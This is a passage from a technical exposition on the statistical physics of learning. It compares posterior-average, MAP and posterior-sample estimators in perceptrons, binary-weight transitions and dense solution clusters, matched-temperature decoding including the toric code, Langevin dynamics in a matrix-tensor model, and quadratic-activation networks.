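| 1.04 | 33.3% | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 11.4% | 10.2% |
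| 10 | 6.2% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| large | $0.625/\alpha$ | $0.50/\alpha$ | $0.44/\alpha$ |

The last row agrees with the constants that Haussler and colleagues, Buhot and colleagues, and Aubin and colleagues report. All three errors go to zero as data accumulate, but their ratios do not go to one. MAP's error is about a fifth lower than the random sample's. MAP also had the lower error under a Gaussian prior, but there it coincided with the posterior average, which it does not do here.

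The geometry of averaging explains why the ratio between the first and last columns tends to $\sqrt2$. In high dimension the majority vote makes the same predictions as the average vector, because the values of $w\cdot x$ across the version space are distributed symmetrically around their mean. Unit vectors with mutual overlap $q$ have an average of length $\sqrt q$, so the average has overlap $q/\sqrt q = \sqrt q$ with the teacher, whereas a single vector has overlap $q$. At $\alpha = 4$ these overlaps are 0.95 and 0.90. For $q$ near 1, $1-\sqrt q$ is about half of $1-q$, and the error is proportional to the square root of these quantities. The factor of two in squared error from the linear-Gaussian case therefore becomes a factor of $\sqrt2$ in angle. Opper and Haussler (1991), in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm*, find that the ratio also approaches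 $\sqrt2$ when some of the training labels are wrong.

By the same geometry, when data are plentiful, the error of an average of $k$ samples is $\sqrt{(k+1)/k}$ times the minimum. The maximum-margin vector's error is 1.13 times the minimum, so it is as good as an average of three or four samples, and finding it takes a single convex optimisation.

The maximum-margin vector falls short of the posterior average because it depends too much on the closest examples. At $\alpha = 4$, it keeps every training example at least 0.24 from the hyperplane, in units where the inputs have standard deviation 1. Buhot and colleagues calculate the same distances for the Bayes-optimal vector. The density of examples near its hyperplane is exponentially small but has no gap, so when there are many examples, some are very close to the hyperplane. The Bayes-optimal vector fits all the training data but lies near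 the boundary of the version space.

### Tuning the penalty

Logistic regression has a lower error with a well-chosen penalty than in the limit where the penalty vanishes. Aubin and colleagues calculated the error of three penalised losses at every penalty strength and compared it with the Bayes-optimal error. With the best penalty at each $\alpha$, the error of logistic regression was within about $10^{-5}$ of the optimum, and that of the hinge loss was slightly further away. Simulations with 1,000 weights, averaged over 20 data sets, agreed with the theory.

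The tuned logistic estimate is a MAP estimate, but its prior variance is chosen to minimise the test error, not to match how the teacher was drawn. The best penalty shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and with a fixed penalty the error falls more slowly than $1/\alpha$. The rate also depends on the loss. Ridge regression treats the labels as real numbers with Gaussian noise, and even with its best penalty its error falls only as $0.24/\sqrt\alpha$. At 100 examples per weight its error is 2.4%, compared with 0.5% for maximum margin.

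A minimiser can even match the posterior average exactly. Buhot and colleagues derive a cost function whose minimum has the Bayes-optimal error, and Aubin and colleagues prove that a specially constructed loss and penalty achieve the same error. Both constructions depend on $\alpha$ and require knowing the teacher's distribution. Such a loss implies a posterior that differs from the true one and peaks at the true posterior's mean.

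These results concern noiseless, linearly separable data. Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression performed very poorly on a teacher whose labels no hyperplane separates. When some examples are mislabelled, the version space can be empty, and the learner's temperature becomes a real choice. In *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule*, Györgyi and Tishby (1989) studied how thermal noise can improve generalisation in that case.

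Worst-case bounds, which must hold for every consistent weight vector at once, are much more pessimistic than any of the three curves and decrease only as $1/\sqrt\alpha$. Aubin and colleagues cite a replica calculation indicating that this rate is tight, because some consistent vectors do generalize that poorly. These vectors occupy so little of the version space that random sampling almost never produces one.

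### Binary weights and the jump to perfect learning

In the binary perceptron, every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, for both teacher and student. The prior is uniform over the $2^d$ possible weight vectors, so all consistent vectors tie for MAP and cooling the posterior has no effect. Differences between trained binary perceptrons come from the algorithms that found them.

A random consistent vector improves gradually at first. Just below $\alpha = 1.245$, the replica equations give it an overlap of about 0.69 with the teacher, or an error of 26%. Above $\alpha = 1.245$, the teacher is the only consistent vector, so the error is zero. Györgyi found this transition in 1990. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) showed that single-layer perceptrons have a discontinuous transition when the weights are discrete, and an error that falls as the inverse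 of the number of examples when the weights vary continuously and the training error is smooth. Similar jumps occur in very wide networks.

A count of the surviving vectors explains the jump. The number of binary vectors at overlap $R$ with the teacher is about $e^{d\,s(R)}$, where

$$s(R) = -\tfrac{1+R}{2}\log\tfrac{1+R}{2} - \tfrac{1-R}{2}\log\tfrac{1-R}{2},$$

and each fits all $\alpha d$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon(R))^{\alpha d}$. The expected number of survivors at overlap $R$ is therefore

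$$\exp\Big(d\,\big[s(R)+\alpha\log(1-\varepsilon(R))\big]\Big).$$

Close to the teacher, the loss of fit outweighs the entropy. Changing one weight out of 1,000 changes the label of 2% of inputs, so the altered vector is expected to make 25 mistakes on 1,250 examples. The probability that it fits all 1,250 examples is about $10^{-11}$. A consistent vector is more likely to exist at a moderate distance, because there are so many more vectors there. As $\alpha$ increases, the range of overlaps for which the bracket is positive shrinks and finally disappears at about 0.70, far from 1. With continuous weights, some consistent vectors are always arbitrarily close to the teacher, so the error can fall smoothly.

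In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin prove that the expected number of other consistent vectors goes to zero above $\alpha = 1.448$ and grows exponentially below it. This improved on the threshold of $\alpha = 2.0821$ in Baum and Lyuu's *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), which gave the first rigorous proof of perfect generalisation.

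The gap between 1.245 and 1.448 shows why the replica method averages the logarithm. With 1,000 weights and $\alpha = 1.3$, the expected number of wrong consistent vectors is about $10^{20}$. A typical data set has none, and the whole average comes from a very small share of unusually uninformative data sets that have a huge number of them.

### A noisy learner gets stuck

Even when the teacher is the only perfect fit, a learner that changes weights at random may not find it. Take the number of training mistakes as the energy and let the learner flip single weights at temperature $T$. If $T$ and $\alpha$ are both large, differences between data sets matter little, and the free energy per weight at overlap $R$ is

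$$\alpha\,\varepsilon(R) - T\,s(R).$$

For $\alpha/T$ above about 1.70, the free energy is lowest at $R = 1$, but a second minimum remains until $\alpha/T = 2.08$, which is also the constant in Baum and Lyuu's theorem. At $\alpha/T = 1.9$, this second minimum lies at $R = 0.675$, where the error is 26%, and a barrier of about $0.018\,T$ per weight separates it from the teacher. A learner that starts from random weights reaches this minimum first, and escaping it takes a time of order $e^{0.018\,d}$, or about $e^{180}$ steps for 10,000 weights.

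A state like this one, which is stable against small changes but does not have the lowest free energy, is called metastable. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that, for intermediate numbers of examples, perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable spin-glass state, a disordered state with many poor minima. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) gives the metastable range at zero temperature as $\alpha = 1.245$ to about 1.5. A noisy learner's long-run distribution may therefore be a poor guide to its weights after any feasible training time.

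### Isolated solutions

The calculation with one changed weight also shows that the teacher has no consistent neighbours when $d$ is large. Since a random consistent vector has the same distribution as the teacher, it has no consistent neighbours either. Baldassi and colleagues use the replica method to confirm this for every $\alpha$. Typical solutions differ from one another in a number of weights proportional to $d$.

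If the labels are random and no teacher exists, solutions exist up to the capacity, $\alpha = 0.833$, and typical ones are again isolated. Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, derives this "frozen" structure for a symmetric variant of the binary perceptron, both from the second moment of the number of solutions and with the replica method.

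Four heuristic algorithms solve the random-label problem up to values of $\alpha$ between 0.69 and 0.75, in a time that grows almost linearly with $d$. Two of them store only small integers and process one example at a time. Their success is unexpected, because the evidence above suggests that training should be infeasible. A search that changes a few weights at a time has no sequence of steadily better solutions to follow, and simulated annealing, the gradual cooling that Geman and Geman used on images, takes a time that grows exponentially with $d$.

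### Dense clusters and local entropy

Baldassi and colleagues resolved the contradiction by examining the solutions that the algorithms return. A random walk starting from such a solution could travel a distance proportional to $d$ while changing one weight at a time and staying within the set of solutions. The number of other solutions at such distances grew exponentially with $d$. The algorithms had found solutions in large connected clusters, which the standard calculation misses because isolated solutions exponentially outnumber the solutions in these clusters.

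To detect the clusters analytically, they count neighbours. Let $\mathcal N(w,\rho)$ be the number of consistent vectors that differ from $w$ in a fraction $\rho$ of the weights. The local entropy is

$$S(w,\rho) = \frac1d\log\mathcal N(w,\rho),$$

and the new distribution over consistent vectors is

$$p_y(w) \propto \mathcal N(w,\rho)^{\,y} = e^{\,y\,d\,S(w,\rho)} .$$

At $y = 0$ this is the posterior. Larger values of $y$ give more weight to vectors with many consistent neighbours, so $y$ acts as an inverse temperature for the energy $-\log\mathcal N$. Cooling with respect to this energy does change the solution.

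The calculation gives vectors with positive local entropy at arbitrarily small $\rho$ for all $\alpha$ below capacity. Near the centre of a cluster, the local entropy is almost what it would be if every vector were consistent. There are about $3\times10^{41}$ ways to change 20 weights out of 1,000. None of these changes turns a typical solution into another solution, but for solutions in the densest regions, the logarithm of the number that do is close to the logarithm of the total. The dense region shrinks as $\alpha$ grows and vanishes at capacity.

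With a teacher, the densest solutions also generalise better than typical ones. In simulations with 10,001 weights, the error of one of the simple algorithms closely matched the calculated error of a vector at a cluster's centre. This error is lower than that of a random consistent vector but higher than that of the vote over all solutions. A plausible reason is that a vector surrounded by solutions resembles their mean, which, as with continuous weights, overlaps more with the teacher than the individual solutions do.

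A perfect posterior sampler would therefore do worse here than a crude heuristic, because it would almost always return one of the isolated solutions, which hold nearly all of the posterior mass. In the two-basin example, the locally wider basin also had the larger total volume, but here the clusters are locally wider while the isolated solutions hold most of the total volume. Maurer's bound does not capture the clusters' advantage, because it depends on the total volume of well-fitting hypotheses and applies to posterior samples, which almost never fall in a cluster.

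Baldassi and colleagues also built a Monte Carlo search algorithm that maximises local entropy, using an approximate count of neighbours at each step. It solved the random-label problem up to at least $\alpha = 0.65$ in almost linear time. They trained multilayer networks with about ten million binary weights on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. These networks fitted the training set perfectly and had a test error of 1.25%. In random walks through the solutions, the starting vector generalised better than those found later, as the theory of clusters would suggest. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extends the analysis to weights with several levels and fixed signs, and to sparse inputs. Most solutions are again isolated, and the accessible ones lie in rare dense regions.

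Baldassi and colleagues support the existence of clusters with simulations and replica calculations, but do not prove it. Their calculation has 13 order parameters and assumes replica symmetry, which becomes inconsistent if $y$ is too large. They therefore stop at the largest $y$ for which the entropy of the chosen vectors is not negative. They also solved a simplified model that does not restrict $y$, using one level of replica symmetry breaking, and got almost identical results. The replica-symmetric solution violates geometric bounds above $\alpha \approx 0.77$ for random labels and 1.1 with a teacher. They conjecture that the connected structure around the dense cores breaks up above these values, leaving the cores isolated and hard to find. Consistent with this conjecture, the four algorithms fail in the teacher-student problem between about $\alpha = 1$ and $1.5$, although the data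 already determine the teacher uniquely in part of this range.

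## A signal hidden in noise: the matched temperature, and whether a noisy learner reaches it

In the binary perceptron, the solutions that make up most of the posterior can differ from the ones that algorithms find. Recovering a signal from noisy measurements raises the same problem, and for one such task physicists can calculate a noisy learner's whole path. The noise in the data determines a temperature at which averaging over the learner's long-run distribution gives the best possible estimate. Whether the learner reaches that distribution in a feasible time depends on the landscape it has to cross.

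### The matched temperature

Bandeira, Perry and Wein (2018), in *Notes on Computational-to-Statistical Gaps*, work with a simple example. There are $n$ hidden signs $\sigma^*_i = \pm1$, and every pair gives one measurement, $Y_{ij} = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sigma^*_i\sigma^*_j$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/n$. Bayes' rule with a flat prior gives

$$p(\sigma|Y) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i<j}Y_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\Big).$$

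In physics terms, $-\sum Y_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j$ is the energy of a magnet with random couplings and $1/\lambda$ is its temperature, so the matched temperature is higher when the signal is weaker. When the energy already includes the noise level, as it has so far, the matched temperature is $T = 1$. With Gaussian noise and a flat prior, a learner that assumes half the true noise variance samples at $T = 1/2$.

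The reason to match the temperature is a symmetry named after the physicist Hidetoshi Nishimori. Draw a signal $x^*$ from the prior, draw data $D$ given that signal, and then draw a posterior sample $x$. The joint probability of the three is

$$p(x^*)\,p(D|x^*)\,p(x|D) = p(D)\,p(x^*|D)\,p(x|D).$$

The right-hand side stays the same if $x$ and $x^*$ trade places. For any function $g$, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}\,g(x^*, x) = \mathbb{E}\,g(x', x),$$

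where $x'$ is a second, independent posterior sample. No statistical test could tell the hidden signal from a sample. The argument needs the true prior and the true noise level, because otherwise the learner draws $x$ from a different distribution than the one $x^*$ follows given the data.

Suppose the signal has $N$ coordinates and squared length $N$. Let $m$ be the average overlap $x\cdot x^*/N$ between a sample and the signal, and $q$ the average overlap between two samples. The identity gives $m = q$, so a learner can estimate its own accuracy by comparing two of its samples. A single sample has squared error $2(1-m)$ per coordinate. The posterior mean has squared length $q$ per coordinate, so its squared error per coordinate is $1 - 2m + q = 1 - m$. A single sample therefore has twice the error of the posterior mean, as in the linear-Gaussian model and image restoration, and this holds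 for every correct prior.

The identity also applies to the fit. On average a posterior sample fits the data exactly as well as the true signal does, with a misfit of half a nat per Gaussian measurement. Under a flat prior, cooling lowers the misfit below that level, and the MAP estimate fits best of all. The extra fit comes from the noise. Bandeira and colleagues accordingly say that maximum likelihood "aims for too low a temperature". (Their example needs one correction, since $\sigma^*$ and $-\sigma^*$ give the same data. The posterior mean is zero, and one has to measure errors up to a global sign.)

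### Decoding a message bit by bit

Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can reconstruct it after noise has corrupted the signal. The most probable message is the MAP estimate, and choosing it minimises the chance of any error. To minimise the expected number of wrong bits, the receiver should instead choose the more probable value of each bit separately, which requires averaging over the whole posterior.

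Suppose a three-bit message has posterior probability 28% for 000 and 18% each for 111, 110, 101 and 011. The MAP message is 000. Each bit is 1 with probability 54%, so bitwise decoding returns 111. The message 111 is correct only 18% of the time, but it has 1.38 wrong bits on average, compared with 1.62 for the MAP message.

In 1993 Ruján proposed decoding at a finite temperature set by the noise in the channel, and Nishimori proved that no other temperature gives fewer wrong bits on average. Sourlas gave the Bayesian explanation in 1994. At this matched temperature, the sign of a bit's thermal average is the bit's more probable value given the received signal. Choosing the more probable value for each bit minimizes the expected number of wrong bits, so decoding at another temperature cannot do better on average.

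### The toric code

The toric code, a scheme for protecting quantum information, shows how much worse decoding performs at zero temperature. Its quantum bits sit on the edges of a square lattice whose opposite sides are joined to form a torus. Suppose each bit flips independently with probability $p$. Measurements reveal the endpoints of the chains of flipped edges but not the chains themselves, and many chains have the same endpoints. Correcting for the wrong chain does no harm if it differs from the actual one only by loops that can shrink to a point, but it corrupts the stored information if the two differ by a loop that winds around the torus. The decoder therefore only has to choose among four classes of equivalent chains.

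A set of $w$ flips has probability proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^w = e^{-w/T}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{\log\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

so with the number of flips as the energy, the matched temperature is 0.46 at 10% noise. Minimum-weight decoding looks for the fewest flips that explain the measurements, which is the MAP estimate of the error. The optimal decoder adds up the probabilities of all the explanations in each class and picks the class with the largest total.

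Suppose the lightest explanation has seven flips and is the only one of that weight, while another class has twenty explanations with eight flips. At 10% noise, an extra flip makes an explanation nine times less probable, so the second class is more probable by 20 to 9, ignoring heavier explanations. Minimum-weight decoding picks the first class and is usually wrong. Below 4.8% noise, an extra flip makes an explanation more than twenty times less probable, so minimum-weight decoding picks the more probable class. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of explanations in a class, and it matters more as the noise increases.

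Each decoder has a threshold noise level below which its failure probability goes to zero as the lattice grows. In 2002 Dennis, Kitaev, Landahl and Preskill showed that the optimal decoder's threshold is the noise level at which a two-dimensional magnet with random bonds loses its order at the matched temperature. Honecker, Picco and Pujol had located this level numerically at 10.94 ± 0.02%. For minimum-weight decoding, Wang, Harrington and Preskill obtained 10.31 ± 0.01% in 2003. Both figures assume perfect measurements. At noise levels between the two, such as 10.6%, the magnet is ordered at the matched temperature but disordered at zero temperature, so cooling destroys the information that the decoder needs. Counting equivalent errors raises the threshold by only about 0.6 percentage points.

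### A matrix and a tensor

Decoding theory says which average to compute. To study whether a sampler can compute it, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Marvels and pitfalls of the Langevin algorithm in noisy high-dimensional inference*, analysed a model they had introduced in 2018. The signal $x^*$ is a random vector of squared length $N$. The learner sees noisy products of its coordinates, two at a time in a matrix and three at a time in a tensor:

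$$Y_{ij} = \frac{x^*_ix^*_j}{\sqrt N} + \text{noise of variance }\Delta_2, \qquad T_{ijk} = \frac{\sqrt2\,x^*_ix^*_jx^*_k}{N} + \text{noise of variance }\Delta_3 .$$

Up to a constant, the energy is

$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{\Delta_2\sqrt N}\sum_{i<j}Y_{ij}\,x_ix_j - \frac{\sqrt2}{\Delta_3N}\sum_{i<j<k}T_{ijk}\,x_ix_jx_k,$$

and the posterior is $e^{-E}$ on the sphere $|x|^2 = N$. The prior is flat there, so cooling the posterior and sharpening the likelihood are the same operation. The ratio $1/\Delta_2$ serves as the signal strength.

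At overlap $m$ with the signal, the informative part of the energy is $-N\,Q(m)$, with

$$Q(m) = \frac{m^2}{2\Delta_2} + \frac{m^3}{3\Delta_3}.$$

A random starting point has an overlap $m$ with the signal of about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.01 for 10,000 coordinates. The matrix's pull towards the signal is proportional to $m$ and the tensor's to $m^2$, so at the start the tensor's pull is a hundred times weaker when the two noise levels are equal. The bumps that the tensor's noise adds to the landscape, however, are full size everywhere. Measuring the tensor more precisely gives it more weight in the energy, which makes the landscape near the start rougher while adding almost no guidance.

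The replica method, now with rigorous proofs, gives the best achievable error as $1 - m^*$, where $m^*$ maximises

$$\Phi(m) = \tfrac12\log(1-m) + \tfrac m2 + \frac{m^2}{4\Delta_2} + \frac{m^3}{6\Delta_3}.$$

The best known efficient method is approximate message passing (AMP). It does not sample. It repeatedly updates an estimate of each coordinate's posterior mean from the others and subtracts the part that merely echoes its previous estimate. Its overlap with the signal follows

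$$m_{t+1} = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + m_t/\Delta_2 + m_t^2/\Delta_3}.$$

Each step multiplies a small overlap by $1/\Delta_2$, so AMP finds the signal whenever the signal strength exceeds 1, whatever the tensor noise. For $\Delta_3 = 0.5$, the formula for $\Phi$ implies that the data partially determine the signal once its strength exceeds about 0.85. Between 0.85 and 1, recovery is possible in principle, but no known efficient algorithm achieves it.

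### Following the noisy learner

Langevin dynamics on the sphere has as many variables as the signal has coordinates. When $N$ is large, three functions of time describe it completely: the overlap $m(t)$ with the signal, the overlap $C(t,s)$ between the learner's states at two times, and the response $R(t,s)$, which measures how far a small push at time $s$ still displaces the learner at time $t$. Physicists call this reduction dynamical mean-field theory and developed it for glasses. The overlap with the signal obeys

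$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\mu(t)\,m(t) + Q'(m(t)) + \int_0^t R(t,s)\,Q''(C(t,s))\,m(s)\,ds .$$

The term with $\mu$ keeps the learner on the sphere, and $Q'(m)$ pulls it toward the signal. The integral is a memory term that comes from the noise in the data. The random forces on the learner depended on its earlier positions, and those forces still influence where it is now. Similar equations govern $C$ and $R$. At $T = 0$ the equations describe gradient flow, which is gradient descent in continuous time.

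An overlap of exactly zero never changes, so Sarao Mannelli and colleagues started the equations at $m = 10^{-40}$ and solved them numerically. They recorded the time to reach half the final overlap. At $\Delta_3 = 1$ this time diverged as a power law near $\Delta_2 = 0.72$, a signal strength of 1.39. Langevin dynamics is impractical for finding weaker signals, although AMP still finds them within a few dozen steps.

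At $\Delta_2 = 0.7$, reducing the tensor noise $\Delta_3$ raised the overlap that the sampler would eventually reach but greatly increased the time it took to get there. After a fixed running time, the overlap was therefore largest at an intermediate noise level and close to zero at the lowest levels.

Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Passed & Spurious*, solved the same equations at zero temperature and analysed a version of AMP that looks for the MAP estimate instead of the posterior mean. The table gives the signal strengths above which each method finds the signal, using the formulas in these studies and their 2019 sequel.

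| Method | $\Delta_3 = 4$ | $\Delta_3 = 1$ | $\Delta_3 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP for the posterior mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Langevin dynamics at the matched temperature | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| AMP for the MAP estimate | 1.21 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Gradient flow | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.56 |

The numerical estimates for gradient flow are 1.35 at $\Delta_3 = 4$ and 1.97 at $\Delta_3 = 1$, close to the formula.

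At $\Delta_3 = 1$ and a signal strength of 1.7, the equations for the two versions of AMP give a squared error per coordinate of 0.44 for the posterior mean, 0.52 for the MAP estimate and 0.89 for a single posterior sample. Gradient flow, the obvious way to look for the MAP estimate, stays uncorrelated with the signal and has an error of 2, worse than the error of 1 from guessing zero. Langevin dynamics does reach the posterior, and averaging its samples gives 0.44. So although MAP is statistically better than a single posterior sample, the sample is easier to reach in reasonable time. As the signal gets stronger, the statistical gap between the posterior mean and MAP closes faster than the algorithmic gap between Langevin dynamics and gradient flow. At a strength of 3, where every method in the table works, the posterior mean has an error of 0.27 and MAP has an error of 0.29.

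### How a sampler gets stuck outside its own posterior

Urbani notes that when the prior and noise level are correct, the posterior has none of the replica symmetry breaking that complicates other glassy systems. Once the data determine the signal, nearly all the probability lies near it. With 10,000 coordinates, $\Delta_3 = 0.5$ and a signal strength of 0.95, the formula for $\Phi$ implies that the region around the signal is at least $e^{46}$ times as probable as all the uncorrelated states together. But a sampler that starts at random begins among the uncorrelated states, because they make up almost the whole sphere.

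The landscape has exponentially many metastable states. Earlier work on glasses without a signal had shown that a random start leads to the so-called threshold states. Stationary points at higher energies than these have many downhill directions, while those at lower energies are stable minima. The threshold states are on the edge of stability, with a few almost flat directions. In the Langevin calculations, the energy first settled near the predicted threshold value and fell further only if the signal was strong enough.

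The signal frees the learner by making these states unstable. It adds a downward curvature of $1/\Delta_2$ in its own direction, which has to compete with the random curvature from the noise. Random matrix theory gives the condition

$$\frac1{\Delta_2} > \sqrt{\frac1{\Delta_2} + \frac{2q}{\Delta_3}},$$

where $q$ is now the overlap between two samples from the same threshold state. When the condition holds, one eigenvalue of the curvature matrix separates from the rest and becomes negative, and the corresponding direction leads towards the signal. This is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

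At the matched temperature, marginal stability requires the square root to equal $1/(1-q)$. At the transition, this gives $q = 1 - \Delta_2$ and a signal strength of $\sqrt{2/\Delta_3}$, or 1 if that is larger. Gradient flow has no thermal spread, so $q = 1$, and the condition becomes a quadratic equation for the signal strength, whose solution is 2 at $\Delta_3 = 1$. At the same $\Delta_3$, Langevin dynamics has $q = 0.29$ at its threshold. Thermal motion averages away about 70% of the tensor's contribution to the random curvature, which is why the noisy learner escapes at a weaker signal than gradient flow, its zero-temperature limit.

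A trapped sampler can appear to have converged if it is checked only over short intervals. In equilibrium at $T = 1$, the response to a small push follows from the learner's spontaneous fluctuations, $R = -\partial C/\partial t$. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues tested this relation at $\Delta_2 = 0.8$ and $\Delta_3 = 0.2$, well inside the region where Langevin dynamics fails. It held over short intervals, as the learner equilibrated within its nearest metastable state. Over longer intervals, the response dropped to about 0.40 of the equilibrium value, close to the replica method's prediction of 0.41 for threshold states.

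The threshold formula assumes that the learner has already settled into threshold states when the signal begins to matter. The formula agrees well with the numerical solutions, but nobody has proved it. A separate replica calculation confirms that metastable states survive in part of the region where AMP succeeds, but the boundary it gives differs from the one from the dynamics, for reasons that remain unclear.

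### Why gradient flow can succeed among bad minima

One common explanation for the success of gradient descent is that hard-looking problems turn out to have no bad minima. *Passed & Spurious* tests this explanation with the Kac-Rice formula, which gives the expected number of minima at each overlap with the signal. At $\Delta_3 = 1$, minima uncorrelated with the signal disappear only above a signal strength of 2.57. Gradient flow already succeeds from about 2, where the landscape still contains exponentially many of them. (A replica calculation of the typical number, which rare data sets cannot inflate, gave nearly the same result.)

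Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, explain this by the order in which the minima become unstable. Gradient flow from a random start approaches the threshold minima, which are the highest in energy, the most numerous and the flattest. As the signal gets stronger, these are the first to become saddles with a downhill direction towards the signal. Deeper minima are more sharply curved and stay stable at stronger signals, but in high dimension a random start almost never lies in their basins. The learner therefore approaches the threshold minima and then descends towards the signal without getting trapped in the deeper ones. In a few dimensions this would not work, because a random start would have a fair chance of landing in any basin.

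The search can be slow even when no bad minima remain. At $\Delta_3 = 4$, the last bad minima vanish at a signal strength of 1.57, where gradient flow is already slow because its threshold is close, near 1.35. The number of bad minima is therefore a poor guide to whether gradient flow succeeds and to how fast it is.

It is less clear how far the mechanism applies to other models. Urbani, a co-author of the Langevin study, calls this model a pathological exception because all the states that trap the dynamics become unstable at the same signal strength, leaving the signal as the only attractor. These assumptions do not hold in phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases. Urbani also doubts that a general theory of gradient descent's threshold is possible, because where gradient descent ends up seems to depend on arbitrary details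 of its first steps.

### What annealing changes

Langevin dynamics can get around the threshold states if the tensor alone is annealed. Lowering the noise levels of the matrix and the tensor together, as ordinary simulated annealing would, does not get it past its threshold. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues kept the matrix at its true noise level, started the tensor's assumed noise variance near 100, and lowered it gradually to the true value. At first the matrix, whose landscape is smooth, almost entirely determines the dynamics, and the learner acquires an overlap with the signal. By the time the tensor gains weight, the overlap is large enough for the tensor to help.

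The schedule has to be slow enough for the first stage to finish. That stage took about 100 time units with $\Delta_2 = 0.7$ and would have taken more than 1,000 with $\Delta_2 = 0.9$, where none of the tested schedules succeeded. In principle, a slow enough schedule should work all the way to AMP's threshold.

The successful learner deliberately uses the wrong noise level for most of the run. The matched temperature still gives the best posterior to sample from, but the learner has to go through mismatched temperatures to reach it. Mismatching the parameters never improves AMP's performance, and why AMP avoids the sampler's difficulties remains an open question. The remedy for the sampler is also specific to this model. It requires splitting the energy into an easy, informative part and a rough part, and most learning problems offer no obvious way to do that.

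AMP is guaranteed to converge only when the measurements have the statistical structure it was designed for, whereas Langevin dynamics needs only the gradient of an energy.

### Several signals in a tensor

Without the matrix, the learner needs many copies of the tensor, because the tensor gives so little guidance near a random start. *Langevin Dynamics for High-Dimensional Optimization* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2026) proves how many it needs when the tensor has order $p$ and contains several orthogonal signals of different strengths. After averaging $M$ noisy copies and rescaling, the signal's pull is of order $\sqrt M\,m^{p-1}$, where $m$ is the overlap, while the noise shifts the overlap by about $N^{-1/2}$. Since $m$ starts near $N^{-1/2}$, the signal's pull exceeds the noise if $M$ is larger than about $N^{p-2}$.

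Their theorem confirms this count for the strongest signal, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent, provided that this signal exceeds the next strongest by a large enough constant factor and the starting overlap has the right sign. To guarantee that Langevin dynamics recovers all the signals, they need $M$ of order $N^{p-1}$, but they attribute this larger count to their method of proof. The learner finds the signals one after another. Once an estimate aligns with one of them, its overlaps with the others fade and the next estimate can grow.

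The results hold at every fixed temperature and for gradient flow. Temperature leaves the power of $N$ unchanged here, whereas in the matrix-tensor model it changed the required signal strength by a constant factor. Temperature does affect which signal each estimate finds. Thermal fluctuations are as large as the initial overlaps and can change their order, so the Langevin theorem requires well-separated signal strengths. In a companion paper, Ben Arous and colleagues show that gradient flow recovers all the signals without that condition, though not necessarily in order of strength.

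For a tensor of order three with 10,000 coordinates, AMP and other methods that improve an estimate step by step need about $N^{p-2} = 10{,}000$ copies, leaving constants aside. Spectral methods, which rearrange the tensor into a matrix and compute its leading eigenvectors, need only about $N^{(p-2)/2} = 100$.

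## Networks with quadratic activations: the smallest-norm fit against the posterior average

Unlike the flat prior on a sphere in the matrix-tensor model, a Gaussian prior on a neural network's weights favours some fits over others. It penalises large weights, but far more weight settings lie at moderate sizes than near zero. We can calculate both of these opposing effects exactly in a two-layer network that squares its hidden units, because training it amounts to estimating a matrix from linear measurements.

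### From weights to a matrix

Let the network have $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units with weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_m$. Its output is

$$f_W(x) = \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\Big(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)^2 = \frac{x^\top S\,x}{d},\qquad S = \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m w_kw_k^\top .$$

The weights affect the output only through $S$, a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix of rank at most $m$ with no negative eigenvalues. Any orthogonal mixing of the hidden units leaves $S$ unchanged, so no amount of data can identify the individual units. After centring and rescaling, each example from a teacher with matrix $S^*$ gives

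$$y_i = \mathrm{Tr}(Z_iS^*) + \text{noise},\qquad Z_i = \frac{x_ix_i^\top - I}{\sqrt d}.$$

The problem is quadratic in the weights but linear in $S$. A symmetric matrix has about $d^2/2$ free entries, so the relevant measure of data is $\alpha = n/d^2$. The theory lets $d$ grow while $\alpha$ and the width ratio $\kappa = m/d$ stay fixed. Inputs and teacher weights are standard Gaussian unless stated otherwise.

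### Penalty and volume

A standard Gaussian prior on the weights contributes the penalty

$$R(W) = \tfrac12\sum_k|w_k|^2 = \tfrac m2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,S .$$

The trace of a matrix without negative eigenvalues equals its nuclear norm. This norm is the matrix counterpart of the LASSO penalty, so a minimiser has many eigenvalues that are exactly zero. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) conclude that weight decay favours solutions that a narrower network could implement. For $m\ge d$, the minimiser's predictions do not depend on the width, provided the strength of the weight decay scales appropriately with it.

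A posterior sample also depends on how many weight settings produce each $S$. Changing variables from $W$ to $S$ gives, for $m\ge d$, the Wishart density

$$p(S)\propto \det(S)^{(m-d-1)/2}\;e^{-\frac m2\mathrm{Tr}\,S}.$$

The exponential factor again comes from the penalty, and the determinant factor measures the volume of weight settings that give the same $S$. With one input, $S = |w|^2/m$, and the settings with a given $S$ form a sphere in $m$ dimensions, which shrinks to a point as $S$ goes to zero. For $m > d+1$, the density goes to zero when any eigenvalue of $S$ does. With 100 inputs and 201 hidden units, lowering one eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the penalty by 45 nats, but it also reduces the log of the determinant factor by 115 nats, which MAP estimation over the weights leaves out.

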